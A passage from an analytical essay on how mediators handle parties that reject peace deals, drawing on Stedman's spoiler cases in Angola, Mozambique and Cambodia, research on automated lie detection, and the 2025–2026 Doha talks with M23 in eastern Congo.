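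Akashi learned more from the Khmer Rouge's demands. It wanted the UN to remove all "foreign forces", which it took to include ethnic Vietnamese civilians, and to dismantle the government's whole administration. The UN could not do the first without violating human rights, and it had nobody to run the country if it did the second. When a party's demands would destroy the agreement it has signed, they are better evidence of its aims than how politely it makes them.

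When both parties are cheating, each can excuse itself by pointing to the other's violations and saying that keeping its own promises would leave it vulnerable. Stedman warns that mediators tend to accept this explanation because it is reasonable and may well be true, and so overlook a party that would have cheated anyway.

### Angola in 1992

In May 1991 UNITA and Angola's MPLA government signed the Bicesse accords, mediated by Portugal, the United States and the Soviet Union. Under the accords, both armies would gather in camps, send some soldiers home and merge the rest, and the country would vote after 18 months. The winner of the presidency would control a highly centralised state, and the loser would be entitled to nothing. Both sides had turned down power-sharing because each expected to win. Conciliation Resources' *Why did Bicesse and Lusaka fail?* adds that the United States saw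 the process largely as a way for UNITA to come to power.

#### The warning signs

By May 1992 about 70% of the estimated 160,000 soldiers had passed through the camps, but only 6,000 had demobilised. Between then and the vote, many more government soldiers than UNITA soldiers went home. Desertion and drunkenness weakened the remaining government army, while UNITA's troops stayed disciplined and ready to fight.

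UNITA also hid weapons and moved soldiers into areas where it had not fought before. It was rumoured to be keeping whole battalions across the border in Zaire. A senior aide to Savimbi defected and told the United States about a plan to take the country in a quick offensive. In August Savimbi himself told officials in Washington that his generals thought a surprise attack would succeed.

Some of the evidence suggested that UNITA was not committed to war. It had asked for a large UN force with an active mandate, an odd request from a party that plans to cheat, while the government had insisted on a small one. Until late summer the Americans and the UN worried more that the government would refuse to accept defeat than that UNITA would. In early September Herman Cohen, the senior US diplomat for Africa, went to Angola to propose that the two leaders share power after the election. Savimbi was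 enthusiastic. President dos Santos showed interest in private but would not commit in public, and nobody planned what to do if Savimbi lost.

#### The return to war

Angolans voted on 29 and 30 September. Representatives of both parties at the 5,800 polling stations signed off on the results, and the UN's quick count agreed with the official one. Dos Santos got about 49.5% and Savimbi 40%, which meant a runoff.

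UNITA alleged massive fraud as soon as the first results came in from the capital, an MPLA stronghold, and hinted in a five-page memo that it would go back to war if it lost. It withdrew its generals from the new joint army. Its leader, Savimbi, retreated to a stronghold and would not take Cohen's calls, so the United States had to appeal to him over the radio. UNITA's forces then attacked across the country, seized large areas and destroyed government arms depots.

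#### Two diagnoses

American diplomats in Luanda, the capital, concluded that Savimbi wanted to rule all of Angola. Edmund De Jarnette, the ambassador-designate, argued that the US should threaten UNITA with military force unless it returned to the peace process. Officials in Washington thought Savimbi only wanted a better deal. This was plausible, because a candidate who stood to lose everything under the accords had good reason to bargain hard.

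Washington chose inducement, pressing the MPLA to share power. South Africa's foreign minister had already visited Savimbi with a plan to shelve the elections and form a unity government. In Stedman's account, these offers convinced Savimbi that other governments would probably tolerate a return to war. UNITA kept fighting, using money from its diamond mines and supplies brought through Zaire. It returned to negotiations in November 1993, after the government had rearmed and retaken territory, the United States had recognised the government, and the UN had imposed sanctions. By then, about 300,000 Angolans had died.

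The diplomats in Luanda predicted Savimbi's behaviour better than Washington did. But nobody tried their ultimatum, so we cannot know whether it would have worked. The outcome also doesn't show which type of spoiler Savimbi was. Stedman was an observer in Angola that year, according to E-International Relations' *Reconciling Actor-Based and Context-Based Theories*. He classes UNITA as a greedy spoiler but also writes that Savimbi saw the conflict in all-or-nothing terms.

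A mediator in October 1992 had little hope of determining Savimbi's type, since even an observer with years of hindsight can't quite settle it, but the mediator didn't need to. The urgent question was whether Savimbi would stop fighting in return for a share of power while he believed he could win the war, and the answer was probably no whichever type he was.

### Why mediators misread a refusal

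Stedman blames such mistakes partly on five "organisational blinders", habits that keep an institution from seeing what a party is doing.

The most dangerous bias for a mediator comes from the job itself. People who have spent months or years negotiating tend to assume that a party's position must be negotiable, which also means that their work is still needed. They seize on any sign that the party is willing to settle and discount signs that it isn't. When the talks fail, they may blame their own organisation for refusing the one request they believe would have saved the talks, or even blame the victim of the attack. In Angola, negotiators who had worked hard for an agreement could not believe that one of its signatories, Jonas Savimbi, was rejecting compromise outright. A senior American policymaker later described the offers made to him as "clutching at straws".

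Prior commitments also mattered in Angola. The United States had armed Savimbi for years, and he had friends and lobbyists throughout Washington. Officials who knew him accepted his version of events, or said the MPLA was no better. French officers had similar ties to Rwanda's Presidential Guard, and the French military ignored clear signs that extremists were planning a genocide.

Doctrine can have the same effect. The UN assumes that parties sign in good faith, so its staff play down violations. Its commitment to impartiality also makes them reluctant to confront a spoiler, for fear of seeming to side with the victim.

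Organisations under pressure often reduce a complicated task to a single goal, which Stedman calls a Holy Grail. In Cambodia the goal was to hold an election, and the UN paid too little attention to the government police who assaulted and killed opposition members during the campaign. Four months before Mozambique's 1994 election, neither the UN nor the US embassy had a plan in case the loser rejected the result, although Angola had gone back to war less than two years earlier because the loser of its election did so.

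Finally, organisations have interests of their own, and officials may ignore evidence for a diagnosis that would require demanding or risky action. In late 1992 the US government was busy with a presidential election and then with Somalia, and the same policymaker said that a tougher line on Savimbi was out of the question.

An AI adviser has no career at stake in the talks, but it could easily pick up these habits. If it works from the mediation team's notes, it starts from the team's assumptions, and if the team asks only for ways to restart negotiations, it will probably supply them. A simple precaution is to ask the AI or a colleague for the strongest argument that the party intends to fight, and for the evidence that would show otherwise.

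### Words and costly acts

Promises are as easy to make as threats. Savimbi gave up nothing by welcoming a power-sharing plan before the vote. An act is better evidence if it would do much more harm to a party that plans to fight than to one that plans to settle. Examples include revealing arms caches, breaking up combat units and letting inspectors arrive unannounced.

Some concessions only appear to weaken the party that makes them. UNITA's soldiers went into the camps, but they remained a single force that could mobilise quickly, and the government's army fell apart faster than theirs did, so the camps improved UNITA's chances in a war. A mediator has to ask what a party could still do after it has complied.

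A frightened party will also refuse an act that leaves it defenceless, however much it wants peace. So it makes sense for a mediator to ask first for concessions that would hamper an offensive more than a defence, such as pulling troops back from newly occupied areas or perhaps giving up long-range artillery. If a party refuses even these after someone has offered it protection, fear becomes a less convincing explanation, but the refusal could still come from greed or deceit.

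### How much a warning sign is worth

Even a fairly reliable sign can mislead when few parties are committed to war. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose 100 parties have refused a settlement, and 10 are committed to war while the other 90 would settle on some terms. Suppose also that 80% of the committed parties and 20% of the others show a warning sign, such as a hidden arms cache. The sign would then appear in 8 committed parties and 18 that would settle.

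The sign appears in 8 of the 10 parties committed to war and in 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of the 26 parties with the sign, or 31%, are therefore committed, so a mediator who treated all 26 as total spoilers would be wrong more than two times out of three. The absence of the sign is a more reliable guide, because only 2 of the 74 parties without it are committed.

If a second sign is just as accurate and independent of the first, both signs will appear in 80% of 80% of the committed parties, or 6.4 of the 10, and in 20% of 20% of the rest, or 3.6 of the 90. Together that makes 10 parties with both signs, of which 6.4 are committed to war, so a party with both signs has a 64% chance of being committed.

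| Evidence | Committed parties flagged | Other parties flagged | Chance that a flagged party is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign checked | – | – | 10% |
| One sign | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Two independent signs | 6.4 | 3.6 | 64% |
| Two signs that always appear together | 8 | 18 | 31% |

Two signs are independent here if, among parties of the same kind, seeing one doesn't make the other more likely. Signs from a single source are rarely independent. If a defector reports both an arms cache and a plan of attack and is lying, both reports are false. Two newspapers may have relied on the same official, so an AI adviser that reads both papers and the official's statement could count one claim three times. Two AI systems that read the same documents don't provide independent opinions either.

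Partial overlap is probably more common. Suppose that among parties showing the first sign, 90% of the committed ones and 60% of the others also show the second. Then 7.2 committed parties and 10.8 others show both signs, so the chance that a party showing both is committed is 40%, not much better than with one sign.

Signs from separate sources can still have a common cause. UNITA's arms caches and its rumoured battalions in Zaire both suggested that it was preparing for war, but a movement that feared betrayal would also have hidden arms and kept troops abroad. A defector's account of a planned offensive was stronger evidence of a commitment to war, because fear explains such a plan less well.

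The result also depends heavily on the assumed share of parties committed to war. If that share were 30 in 100, a party with one flag would have a 63% chance of being committed to war, instead of 31%. A mediator can't estimate the share from Stedman's five cases, because he chose them to compare successes with failures. The mediator has to guess, and should check whether a different guess would change the decision. A 31% chance of war is enough reason to prepare for one, which nobody did in Angola, but it is weak grounds for excluding a party.

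### Can AI detect lies?

A system that could detect lies would give the mediator another sign of whether a party is bargaining hard or committed to war, but people are bad at detecting them. In Markowitz and Hancock's *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (2024), people judged statements correctly 50% to 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Experience in a job such as policing does not help much, according to the research reviewed in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), although structured methods of interviewing and scoring statements can reach around 70% accuracy.

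Software does about as well as those methods. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 computer models that judged written or transcribed statements. The models averaged 74.4% accuracy where half the statements were lies. Large language models were about one percentage point less accurate than simple statistical methods, perhaps because researchers mostly prompted them instead of training them for the task. The review covers work up to March 2025, so it misses the newest systems.

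If a detector were right 74.4% of the time about both kinds of party in the example above, a flag from it would raise the estimated chance that a party is committed to war from 10% to 24%. The flag would be useful evidence, but weaker than the arms cache.

Tests of more recent language models have been less encouraging. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, 700 statements from sources such as court trials, hotel reviews and interviews with students who denied cheating. Across 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.6% of the time. At that accuracy, a flag in the example would raise the probability from 10% to only about 12%.

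To test whether expert knowledge helps, the experiment also had the models apply seven theories of deception, with and without passages from the academic literature. The passages made no difference to accuracy. The choice of theory changed how suspicious the models were. They judged 32% of statements to be true under one theory and 88% under another. Rewording an AI adviser's instructions could likewise make it more suspicious, so that it accused parties of deception more often but no more accurately.

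Role-play doesn't seem to help AI models detect lies either. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025), an earlier set of 12 studies, tested an older Google model. The model was most accurate on statements about friends, at 57.7%, and whether it posed as an FBI agent or an undergraduate made no meaningful difference.

#### Lies in negotiations

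Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each running a European country before the First World War, make deals in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Players can promise support and attack instead. In 12 games where players marked their own lies as they wrote them, about 5% of the messages were lies.

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, tested two ways of finding these lies in a sample of 1,000 messages. The first was to ask a small version of the language model Llama 3.1, which caught 55% of the lies but flagged 45.5% of all messages. Only 9.5% of the flagged messages were lies, compared with 8% of the whole sample, so the flags barely helped a player spot lies.

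The other method looked at what each player stood to gain. It used part of CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI, that estimates how well each player will do after any combination of moves. For each proposal, it calculated three things:

- how much the recipient would gain by going along, if the sender kept the promise
- how much the recipient would lose if the sender broke it
- how much the sender would gain by getting the recipient to go along and then breaking the promise

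A classifier combined these numbers with the wording of the message. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. It missed the other 61 lies, mostly because they did not propose a specific move it could analyse. In a larger collection of games, human reviewers confirmed 73% of its flags.

This fits the evidence from Angola, where the most useful question about UNITA in the summer of 1992 was what it would gain by attacking if the government kept its side of the bargain. That gain grew as the government's army shrank. But a mediator can't learn to estimate such gains the way CICERO could learn the value of a position, from a huge number of games with fixed rules, because no one can replay a civil war.

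*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) studied the British game show *Golden Balls*, where two contestants talk and then secretly choose to split or steal a prize that averaged over £13,000. If both steal, neither gets anything. Nearly all of them promised to split, but 46% stole. People watching the conversations were poor at predicting who would steal, and a simple algorithm did significantly better. So words and manner can give some information about what people will do, even when nearly everyone makes the same promise.

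In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), an AI monitor watched language models negotiate over a used car, and 83.3% of its alerts about deception were correct. But the researchers had told the seller to hide a faulty transmission. Where deception is rarer, a larger share of the same monitor's alerts would be false.

### From games to armed groups

Lie-detection models will probably do worse in a peace process than in research. Loconte and colleagues found that 82% of the research reports used English and 42% used fake reviews, while only 12% had a way to verify which statements were true. Accuracy fell by almost five percentage points on average when researchers tested a model on new data. In some studies, it fell to chance when a model trained on lies about opinions had to judge lies about intentions, and some verbal cues did not carry over from one language to another. A movement's statement to a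 mediator is often about intentions, and it may be written by a committee and reach the mediator through an interpreter.

The board game Diplomacy has a different limitation. No player would prefer a lasting settlement, because each is trying to take over most of the board. The game can show whether a message is a lie, but not whether its sender wants peace.

Even with a perfect lie detector, a mediator could not reliably tell hard bargaining from a commitment to war, because hard bargainers lie about the least they would accept and parties committed to war sometimes tell the truth. Hutu extremists, for example, publicly called for the extermination of the Tutsi months before the genocide. A leader who promises to respect an election may also mean it for as long as victory seems likely. The mediator would then have no lie to detect, and would learn more by asking what the party could do the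 day after it lost.

An AI adviser can help with that question without judging anyone's honesty. It can keep a dated record of what each party promised and did, and trace each report to its original source so that the team doesn't count it twice. If the team does use a lie detector, it matters when mediators see the result. In the *Golden Balls* experiment, the algorithm's warnings strongly influenced viewers who saw them before watching the conversation, but had much less effect on those who saw them afterward. Seeing the warning first made viewers more accurate because the algorithm was better than they were. If a detector is barely better than chance, mediators should write down their own assessment before they see its result.

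## When does it work to bring the rejecting party in?

Outsiders who oversee a peace process usually try inducement first. Stedman calls it their "default mode" and thinks they often choose it without asking whether it suits the party they face. Outsiders relied mainly on inducement in three of Stedman's cases, and it worked only with RENAMO in Mozambique. UNITA in Angola took the offers as a sign that it could keep fighting, and Cambodia's government used them to hold on to power it had lost at the polls.

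### RENAMO in Mozambique

RENAMO was a guerrilla movement that apartheid South Africa had trained and supported. It could not defeat Mozambique's government, but it had made most of the country ungovernable, partly by killing civilians and forcing children to fight. The two sides signed a peace agreement in October 1992. UN officials had just watched Savimbi go back to war in Angola, and they doubted that RENAMO meant to keep its word.

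The UN was slow to send peacekeepers, which gave both sides an excuse to stall. After the peacekeepers arrived, RENAMO still boycotted the process for three months. The UN's special representative, Aldo Ajello, had to work out what would bring RENAMO back.

The agreement's mediators told Ajello that RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, wanted recognition as well as security. Dhlakama wanted others to accept that RENAMO had fought for a just cause, had support inside Mozambique and was not South Africa's puppet. Leaders of neighbouring countries disliked RENAMO but met Dhlakama and treated him as a national politician. They and the UN also made clear that this recognition depended on RENAMO keeping its commitments.

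The mediators had also promised money to help RENAMO become a political party. Italy, Ajello's home country, provided $15 million, which Ajello could release bit by bit as RENAMO complied. This gave him a lot of leverage, because Mozambique had few valuable goods that a rebel army could easily sell.

The rewards also encouraged Dhlakama to ask for more. Ajello settled several disputes over the troop camps by granting demands that went beyond the peace agreement, and new grievances followed. Eventually Ajello threatened to withdraw the UN mission, and used a visit by the UN secretary-general in October 1993 to reinforce the threat. RENAMO renewed its promises and began to keep more of them. But the threat became less credible as the election approached. The UN had spent $800 million on the peace process, and RENAMO did not believe it would leave before the vote.

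Both sides still had several thousand soldiers in reserve at the October 1994 election. The loser could have used them to do a lot of damage, but not to win the war quickly, as Savimbi had expected to do. RENAMO tried to boycott the election. Diplomats from Zimbabwe and South Africa then met Dhlakama and warned him that their governments would not accept any obstruction. The UN and the United States appealed to his wish to be a legitimate democratic leader and promised to investigate any fraud. RENAMO returned to the election, dropped its fraud allegations and took its seats in parliament.

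Sindre's *The political integration of armed groups in a changing global security landscape* counts Mozambique among the countries where a former rebel party contributed to long-term stability. This slightly overstates the stability, since RENAMO kept some armed men, fought the government again on a smaller scale from 2013, and signed another peace agreement in 2019. Still, the civil war that had killed 800,000 people did not return.

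### The conditions for inducement

Stedman draws five conditions from these cases:

- The party has limited aims.
- Outside governments and organisations agree on which of its demands are legitimate.
- They control the rewards, so the party can't get the same things elsewhere.
- They combine inducement with socialization, so that the party learns to compete by democratic rules.
- They can make a credible threat that sets a limit to its demands.

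Asking what the party says is wrong helps a mediator judge which demands are legitimate. A party that says it is afraid will ask for protection, one that says the terms are unfair will ask for a bigger share, and one that says its cause is just will ask for recognition. RENAMO made all three kinds of demand. Recognition was probably the easiest to grant, since it took nothing from the government's budget or army.

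The limit matters because a movement has reason to keep boycotting if it gains more than it loses on average. Suppose each boycott loses the movement 1 unit of time and goodwill, and half the time wins it a concession worth 4. The movement then gains an average of 1 per boycott. Boycotts become a net loss only if the mediator gives in less than a quarter of the time, or if someone raises the loss from each boycott above 2. Ajello found it hard to refuse concessions, but Zimbabwe and South Africa could increase the loss. A mediator without such neighbours can at least handle reasonable requests through a regular procedure, so that a party can get a hearing without walking out.

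Mozambique is the only case that supports these conditions, and it eventually met all of them, so we can't tell which mattered most. Limited aims are the hardest condition to confirm in advance. Experienced observers of Mozambique doubted that Dhlakama's aims were limited, and RENAMO's brutality seemed to support their doubts. Greenhill and Major would put more weight on the fact that RENAMO had no money and no prospect of a quick victory. A mediator can check for both, and for whether the neighbours agree. If the answers are favourable, inducement may be worth trying while the party's aims are still uncertain, as long as each reward is given in exchange for a step that makes a return to war harder.

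### Cambodia's government

The State of Cambodia, as Hun Sen's government called itself, had signed the Paris accords along with the Khmer Rouge. The accords gave the UN mission authority over much of the government's administration, but Yasushi Akashi, the head of the mission, rarely used it. When officials ignored the UN's instructions or police attacked the opposition, Akashi usually did nothing or tried to persuade the government in private. Gerald Porcell, the head of the UN's civil administration, resigned in February 1993, complaining that the mission lacked the political will to apply the accords. The mission created a special prosecutor's office but restrained it for fear of breaking ties with the government.

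Hun Sen's party lost the May election to the royalist party, FUNCINPEC, and rioted. Akashi promised to investigate its claims of fraud and urged FUNCINPEC's leader, Prince Norodom Ranariddh, to be conciliatory. Prince Norodom Sihanouk then mediated a power-sharing deal that kept Hun Sen's party in office. Akashi defended the deal as practical because FUNCINPEC had popular support and Hun Sen's party had the experienced administrators. In July 1997 Hun Sen's forces attacked FUNCINPEC, drove Ranariddh into exile and killed some of the party's officials.

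RENAMO's money depended at least partly on its compliance, but the UN tolerated Hun Sen's government whether or not it complied. Akashi believed the UN could not risk a confrontation, because there would be no election if the government walked out. Stedman replies that the government needed the UN too. It wanted an election that would bring it international recognition and support against the Khmer Rouge, and Akashi could have made that support depend on the government's conduct. Nobody knows whether this would have worked, and because Hun Sen had the police and an army, a tougher line might have restarted the war.

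Stedman recommends a long effort at socialization for a greedy party like this one, but none of the five cases shows a greedy party changing in this way. The recommendation rests only on the failure of inducement in Angola and Cambodia.

### Does inclusion reward violence?

People often object that bringing armed groups in teaches them, and anyone watching, that violence works. *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (Thomas 2014) provides some of the best evidence for this objection. Thomas studied 106 rebel groups in African civil wars between 1989 and 2010. For each month of fighting, Thomas recorded whether the government held formal talks with the group and which of the group's demands it met. Thomas then tested whether groups that carried out more terror attacks in one month got more talks and concessions in the next, after allowing for the rebels' strength, the length of the war, outside mediation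 and other factors.

Each additional attack was associated with about 16% higher odds of talks. For an otherwise average group, the estimated chance of talks was about 30% after a month with no attacks, 50% after a month with six and 88% after a month with 20. The 30% looks too high, because Thomas found talks in only 403 months and the analysis covers 2,220. The differences between groups are probably more reliable than these percentages.

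Groups with ten attacks also won substantial concessions at almost twice the rate of groups with none. For political concessions alone, which exclude matters such as food, medicine and security, Thomas's estimates still imply a rate about 1.6 times as high.

Thomas argues that attacks show civilians the government can't protect them, and provoke reprisals that drive more of them to the rebels. The government then negotiates because its position is getting worse. If that is right, refusing to talk won't stop violence from helping the rebels. Protecting civilians better and carrying out reprisals more carefully would do more.

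The results don't prove that the attacks caused the talks. A group that expects negotiations may attack more to improve its bargaining position, and a losing government may both suffer more attacks and be more willing to talk. The average was only 0.36 attacks a month, so the estimates for 10 or 20 attacks are based on few cases. Thomas also doesn't test whether the concessions helped to end a war or led other groups to copy the tactic. Getting talks is also different from winning, and the political scientist Page Fortna found in 2015 that rebels who used terrorism were less likely than other rebels to achieve their political aims.

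#### The case for inclusion

Political scientists such as Fen Hampson and Roy Licklider have argued for including the warring parties, because those left out have little reason to respect a deal and may be able to wreck it. Ghais (2019, summarised by the War Prevention Initiative) compared rebel groups in Chad and the Philippines, where each government negotiated with one group and excluded another. In Chad the two groups had the same grievances and goal, but the one in the talks compromised and the excluded one went back to fighting. In the Philippines an excluded group launched an assault in protest. However, the governments chose whom to talk to, and may have picked the groups that were already more willing to settle.

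Things other than violence also get groups into talks. *Reputation and Restraint*, by Kalin, Pearson and Lounsbery, covers 88 pairs of governments and rebel groups around the world from 1980 to 2011. All the rebel groups had used terrorism. The odds of negotiation were about three times as high for groups that provided public services such as schools and clinics. Among groups that had killed no civilians in the previous year, the odds were more than four times as high for those with links to a political party. The advantage of party links shrank as the killings rose, and a rough calculation from the paper's estimates suggests it was gone at around 170 deaths a year.

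Kalin and colleagues found no sign that killing more civilians brought a group more talks. Thomas counted attacks instead of deaths and looked at months instead of years, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Groups that provided public services killed about twice as many civilians on average as those that did not. Still, the finding that killing more civilians didn't bring more talks gives a mediator a reason to make formal talks depend on an end to attacks on civilians. In Northern Ireland, Sinn Féin became a credible participant only after its armed ally, the IRA, had declared a ceasefire.

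### Contact, a seat and concessions

A mediator can bring a party in by keeping a channel open to it, giving it a seat in formal talks, or granting some of its demands. The objection that this rewards violence applies much more to some of these than to others.

Of the ways to include a rejecting party, contact gives it the least. Through a private channel, a mediator can learn what the party wants, pass on a warning or arrange for aid to cross a front line, without anyone recognising the party's claims. The main danger is exposure, since the other side may feel betrayed if it learns of the channel from someone else. The party may also use the conversation to gain time or to find out what its enemy would accept. Thomas's data leave out secret talks and talks through intermediaries, so we can't use them to judge whether violence helps a party gain this kind of access.

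A seat in formal talks is valuable in itself. Of the 106 groups Thomas studied, 36 had explicitly demanded negotiations with the government. A seat gives a group recognition and a chance to hold up the agenda, and it can weaken rivals that stayed peaceful. When Israel negotiated a ceasefire with Hamas in 2012, members of the rival Palestinian party Fatah complained that their own nonviolent approach had brought them nothing. In Rwanda, the UN and the United States urged the forces carrying out the genocide to return to negotiations while the killing continued. Stedman thinks those forces learned from this that they could commit genocide and still keep their place in the talks.

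A mediator can give a party a seat at the talks without offering it concessions. It can hear the party's demand in full, and even put it on the agenda, without supporting it. This matters because concessions change who holds money, office or territory, and usually leave another party worse off. They are often hard to take back, and they can encourage a greedy party to demand more.

It therefore makes sense to set different conditions for contact, a seat at the talks, and concessions. Where the law allows, contact can start early and with few conditions. A seat can depend on conduct, such as a halt to attacks on civilians. Concessions can wait until the party has taken steps that someone else has verified.

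### The Doha talks with M23

M23, a Rwandan-backed rebel movement in eastern Congo, gained a place in peace talks by fighting. Congo's government refused to negotiate with it directly until the rebels had captured Goma and Bukavu, the region's main cities, in early 2025. Talks in Qatar followed, and in November 2025 the two sides signed the Doha framework for a comprehensive peace agreement.

They met again in Switzerland in August 2026 and agreed on a roadmap and a mechanism to track each side's commitments. They also scheduled the first mission to verify the ceasefire (allAfrica, *AFC/M23, Kinshasa Agree On Roadmap to Move Peace Talks Forward*, 2026) and agreed on a standard system for reporting violations (*DRC, M23 Rebels Agree on Peace Talks Roadmap*, 2026). But the fighting continued, and M23 accused the army of drone attacks that had hurt civilians. On 13 October the UN envoy for the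 region, Huang Xia, told the Security Council that a real ceasefire was struggling to take hold (allAfrica, *Est de la RDC*, 2026).

By then the government faced a changed opponent. On 12 October Joseph Kabila, Congo's president until 2019, became head of a new movement, the FRN, which replaced the alliance that M23 had belonged to. M23's long-time commander, Sultani Makenga, kept control of the armed wing, according to allAfrica's *RDC* (2026). allAfrica's *Kabila-Led FRN Takes Over Doha Peace Talks With Kinshasa* (2026) reports that the FRN took over all the alliance's commitments, including those from Doha.

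James Swan, the head of the UN mission, met the FRN in Goma on 3 November to discuss the Doha process and the renewed fighting, according to allAfrica's *Goma* (2026). Two days later the FRN was fighting the army and allied militias in several places (The Observer, *Fresh fighting erupts in North and South Kivu amid renewed peace efforts*, 2026). In mid-November it reportedly captured a hill in South Kivu (Mann, *Kabila's Armed Front Reportedly Takes Hill*, 2026).

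Giving M23 a seat has produced procedures but no lasting ceasefire a year after the framework. This is unsurprising under Stedman's conditions. The mediators have broad support from the United States, Qatar and the African Union, but they don't control the rewards, because the movement holds territory and has had help from Rwanda. Its aims may also have grown. A former president could want power in the capital, which would be much harder to accommodate than security in the east.

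Recognition may be the one thing the mediators can still offer the FRN. Diplomats and analysts see the group's new name as an attempt to look like a national Congolese movement instead of a Rwandan proxy. If the FRN wants that recognition as much as Dhlakama did, the mediators could make it conditional on compliance. The government would have to comply too, since it can hardly expect the FRN to stop shooting if its own forces don't.

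### Tracking compliance and pricing concessions

An AI adviser could help run a system like the one the parties agreed on in August. For each promise a party made, its record could also show the deadline, who checked whether the promise was kept, and which reward depends on it. The record could also mark the clashes that inspectors have confirmed. A simple count of reported violations would be misleading, because one side may just report more of them.

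The record should also cover outsiders' promises. In Mozambique, the UN's peacekeepers were late, and a list of RENAMO's missed deadlines that left this out would have made RENAMO look much worse. The mediator, or whoever controls the reward, then has to decide whether a violation is serious enough to justify withholding it.

The adviser could also estimate what a concession is worth to a party and when to deliver it. Suppose a movement values peace on the current terms at 40 and continued fighting at 50. A payment of 12 would raise the value of peace to 52. But if donors pay it all in advance, the movement can take the money and keep fighting, which is worth 62. If they pay only after it disarms, it will accept only if it thinks the chance of being paid is more than about 83%, because the expected payment must be greater than 10 for it to prefer peace.

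Paying in instalments reduces both risks, but only if the movement gives up real fighting power for each payment. Suppose the donors pay 3 after the first group of soldiers disarms. From then on, peace is worth 49 to the movement, counting the 9 still to come. If disarming those soldiers has cut the value of fighting to 45, the movement will carry on with the deal. If the movement has only handed in broken rifles, fighting is still worth 50, and it does better to leave with the money.

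For a real movement these numbers would be guesses, so an adviser should try a range of them. It should also work out what each concession takes from the other parties. Giving one movement an extra ministry reduces another party's share, and could leave that party with less than it expects to get from going back to war.

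## When does peace hold without the rejecting party?

When nobody can meet a party's demands without giving another party a reason to fight, the mediator can try to make peace among the willing parties and go on without the rest. Stedman calls this the departing-train strategy, and he treats the UN's 1993 election in Cambodia, held despite a boycott and attacks by the Khmer Rouge, as its prototype.

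### The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia

The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of nearly two million Cambodians while ruling the country in the 1970s. Diplomats included it in the peace process anyway because they thought nobody could defeat it and hoped peace would marginalise it. The four Cambodian parties signed the Paris accords in October 1991, largely because their foreign backers forced them to.

On 30 May 1992 Khmer Rouge soldiers refused to let a UN convoy into their territory, although Akashi, the head of the UN mission, and General John Sanderson, its military commander, were travelling with it. Akashi turned back. The four armies were supposed to start gathering in camps and disarming in June, but the Khmer Rouge refused, saying that Vietnamese forces were still in Cambodia and that the UN had not taken control of the government's administration.

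Sanderson's deputy, the French general Michel Loridon, wanted a show of force. He believed that the UN already had the legal authority for one, and that all four parties would stop taking the UN seriously if it did nothing. Akashi and Sanderson disagreed. Their troops were not organised for an offensive, and the countries that had sent them would probably oppose fighting a war. Force might also split the Core Group, the states behind the accords, which included the five permanent members of the Security Council, Japan and Australia. Akashi also worried that weakening the Khmer Rouge might tempt the government to try for outright victory, because the royalists were weaker than the government and relied partly on the Khmer Rouge to counterbalance it.

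Akashi tried to negotiate first, and concluded that the Khmer Rouge's main demands would destroy the agreement. In July 1992 he wrote to the UN secretary-general that the party was seeking what it had failed to win on the battlefield or in the Paris talks. He recommended "patient persuasion" and "sustained pressure", and advised keeping a place open for the Khmer Rouge so that its followers would not become a permanently aggrieved minority.

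Australia's foreign ministry developed this into a policy paper in September, and the Core Group adopted its approach. The transitional council, on which all the Cambodian parties sat, also ruled that the demands were illegitimate. So other Cambodians and the states that had drafted the accords supported Akashi's judgment.

The election in May 1993 served as the deadline, and the UN made clear that it would go ahead with or without the Khmer Rouge. Sanderson moved battalions to protect the vote and even used soldiers from the other three Cambodian armies to help. This was a long way from traditional neutrality, but Sanderson justified it by saying that the soldiers were there to stop anyone who tried to disrupt the election. The UN also set up a radio station to assure voters that their ballots were secret and to counter Khmer Rouge propaganda, although officials at UN headquarters had objected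 that a station would make the mission look partial.

#### China and Thailand

Akashi hoped that China and Thailand would put pressure on the Khmer Rouge but was not confident about either. China had lost influence over the movement when it ended its aid after the accords. Thai generals were trading illegally in timber and gems with the Khmer Rouge, and their government was unwilling to stop them. Akashi wanted stronger checkpoints along the border to keep arms and fuel from going in and logs and gems from coming out.

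Both countries went along with a non-binding Security Council resolution on economic sanctions, and both openly supported the election as it approached. The Khmer Rouge attacked the UN more often in March and April 1993, but it never launched an offensive against the vote.

Stedman considers the strategy vindicated by the Khmer Rouge's later decline. The movement split badly in 1996, and in June 1997 soldiers who wanted to end the war deposed its leader, Pol Pot. But the collapse took three years, and China had cut off its aid before the UN adopted the strategy, so the Khmer Rouge might have declined anyway. There is stronger evidence that the strategy protected the election.

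### What the strategy depends on

Stedman recommends the "departing train" strategy, in which the peace process goes ahead without the spoiler, for total spoilers, because concessions strengthen such a party and threats do little to move it. The strategy is meant to change the balance of power by giving the willing parties recognition and protection and cutting off the spoiler's money, weapons and recognition.

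Cambodia had several advantages. Three of the four parties were still willing to take part, and they could hold an election without the fourth, the Khmer Rouge. The UN had troops to protect them. The Khmer Rouge's former backers did not help it, and it was too weak to win the war quickly. Angola in 1992 had almost none of these advantages. There were only two armies, so once UNITA went back to war, the government had nobody left to make peace with. A mediator considering going on without a party should first check that the others could carry out the agreement by themselves. An AI adviser can help by marking every clause in a draft that needs the absent party's cooperation, such as one that calls for a joint army or a road through its territory.

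Proceeding without the rejecting party has two weaknesses, and Cambodia suffered from both. First, it makes the process more dependent on the parties that stay, and a party that knows it is indispensable can get away with a lot. Going on without the Khmer Rouge made Akashi even more reluctant to confront Hun Sen's government.

The willing parties are also vulnerable once the outsiders leave. The UN mission had been gone for nearly four years when Hun Sen turned on the royalists in July 1997. By then the Khmer Rouge was not much of a counterweight to him, which is close to what Akashi had feared in 1992. Stedman counts the handling of the Khmer Rouge as a success and the handling of the government as a failure, but the success probably contributed to the failure. Before a mediator excludes one party, it should ask which of the remaining parties gains most and who will restrain that party five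 years later.

### Do agreements last when they leave a group out?

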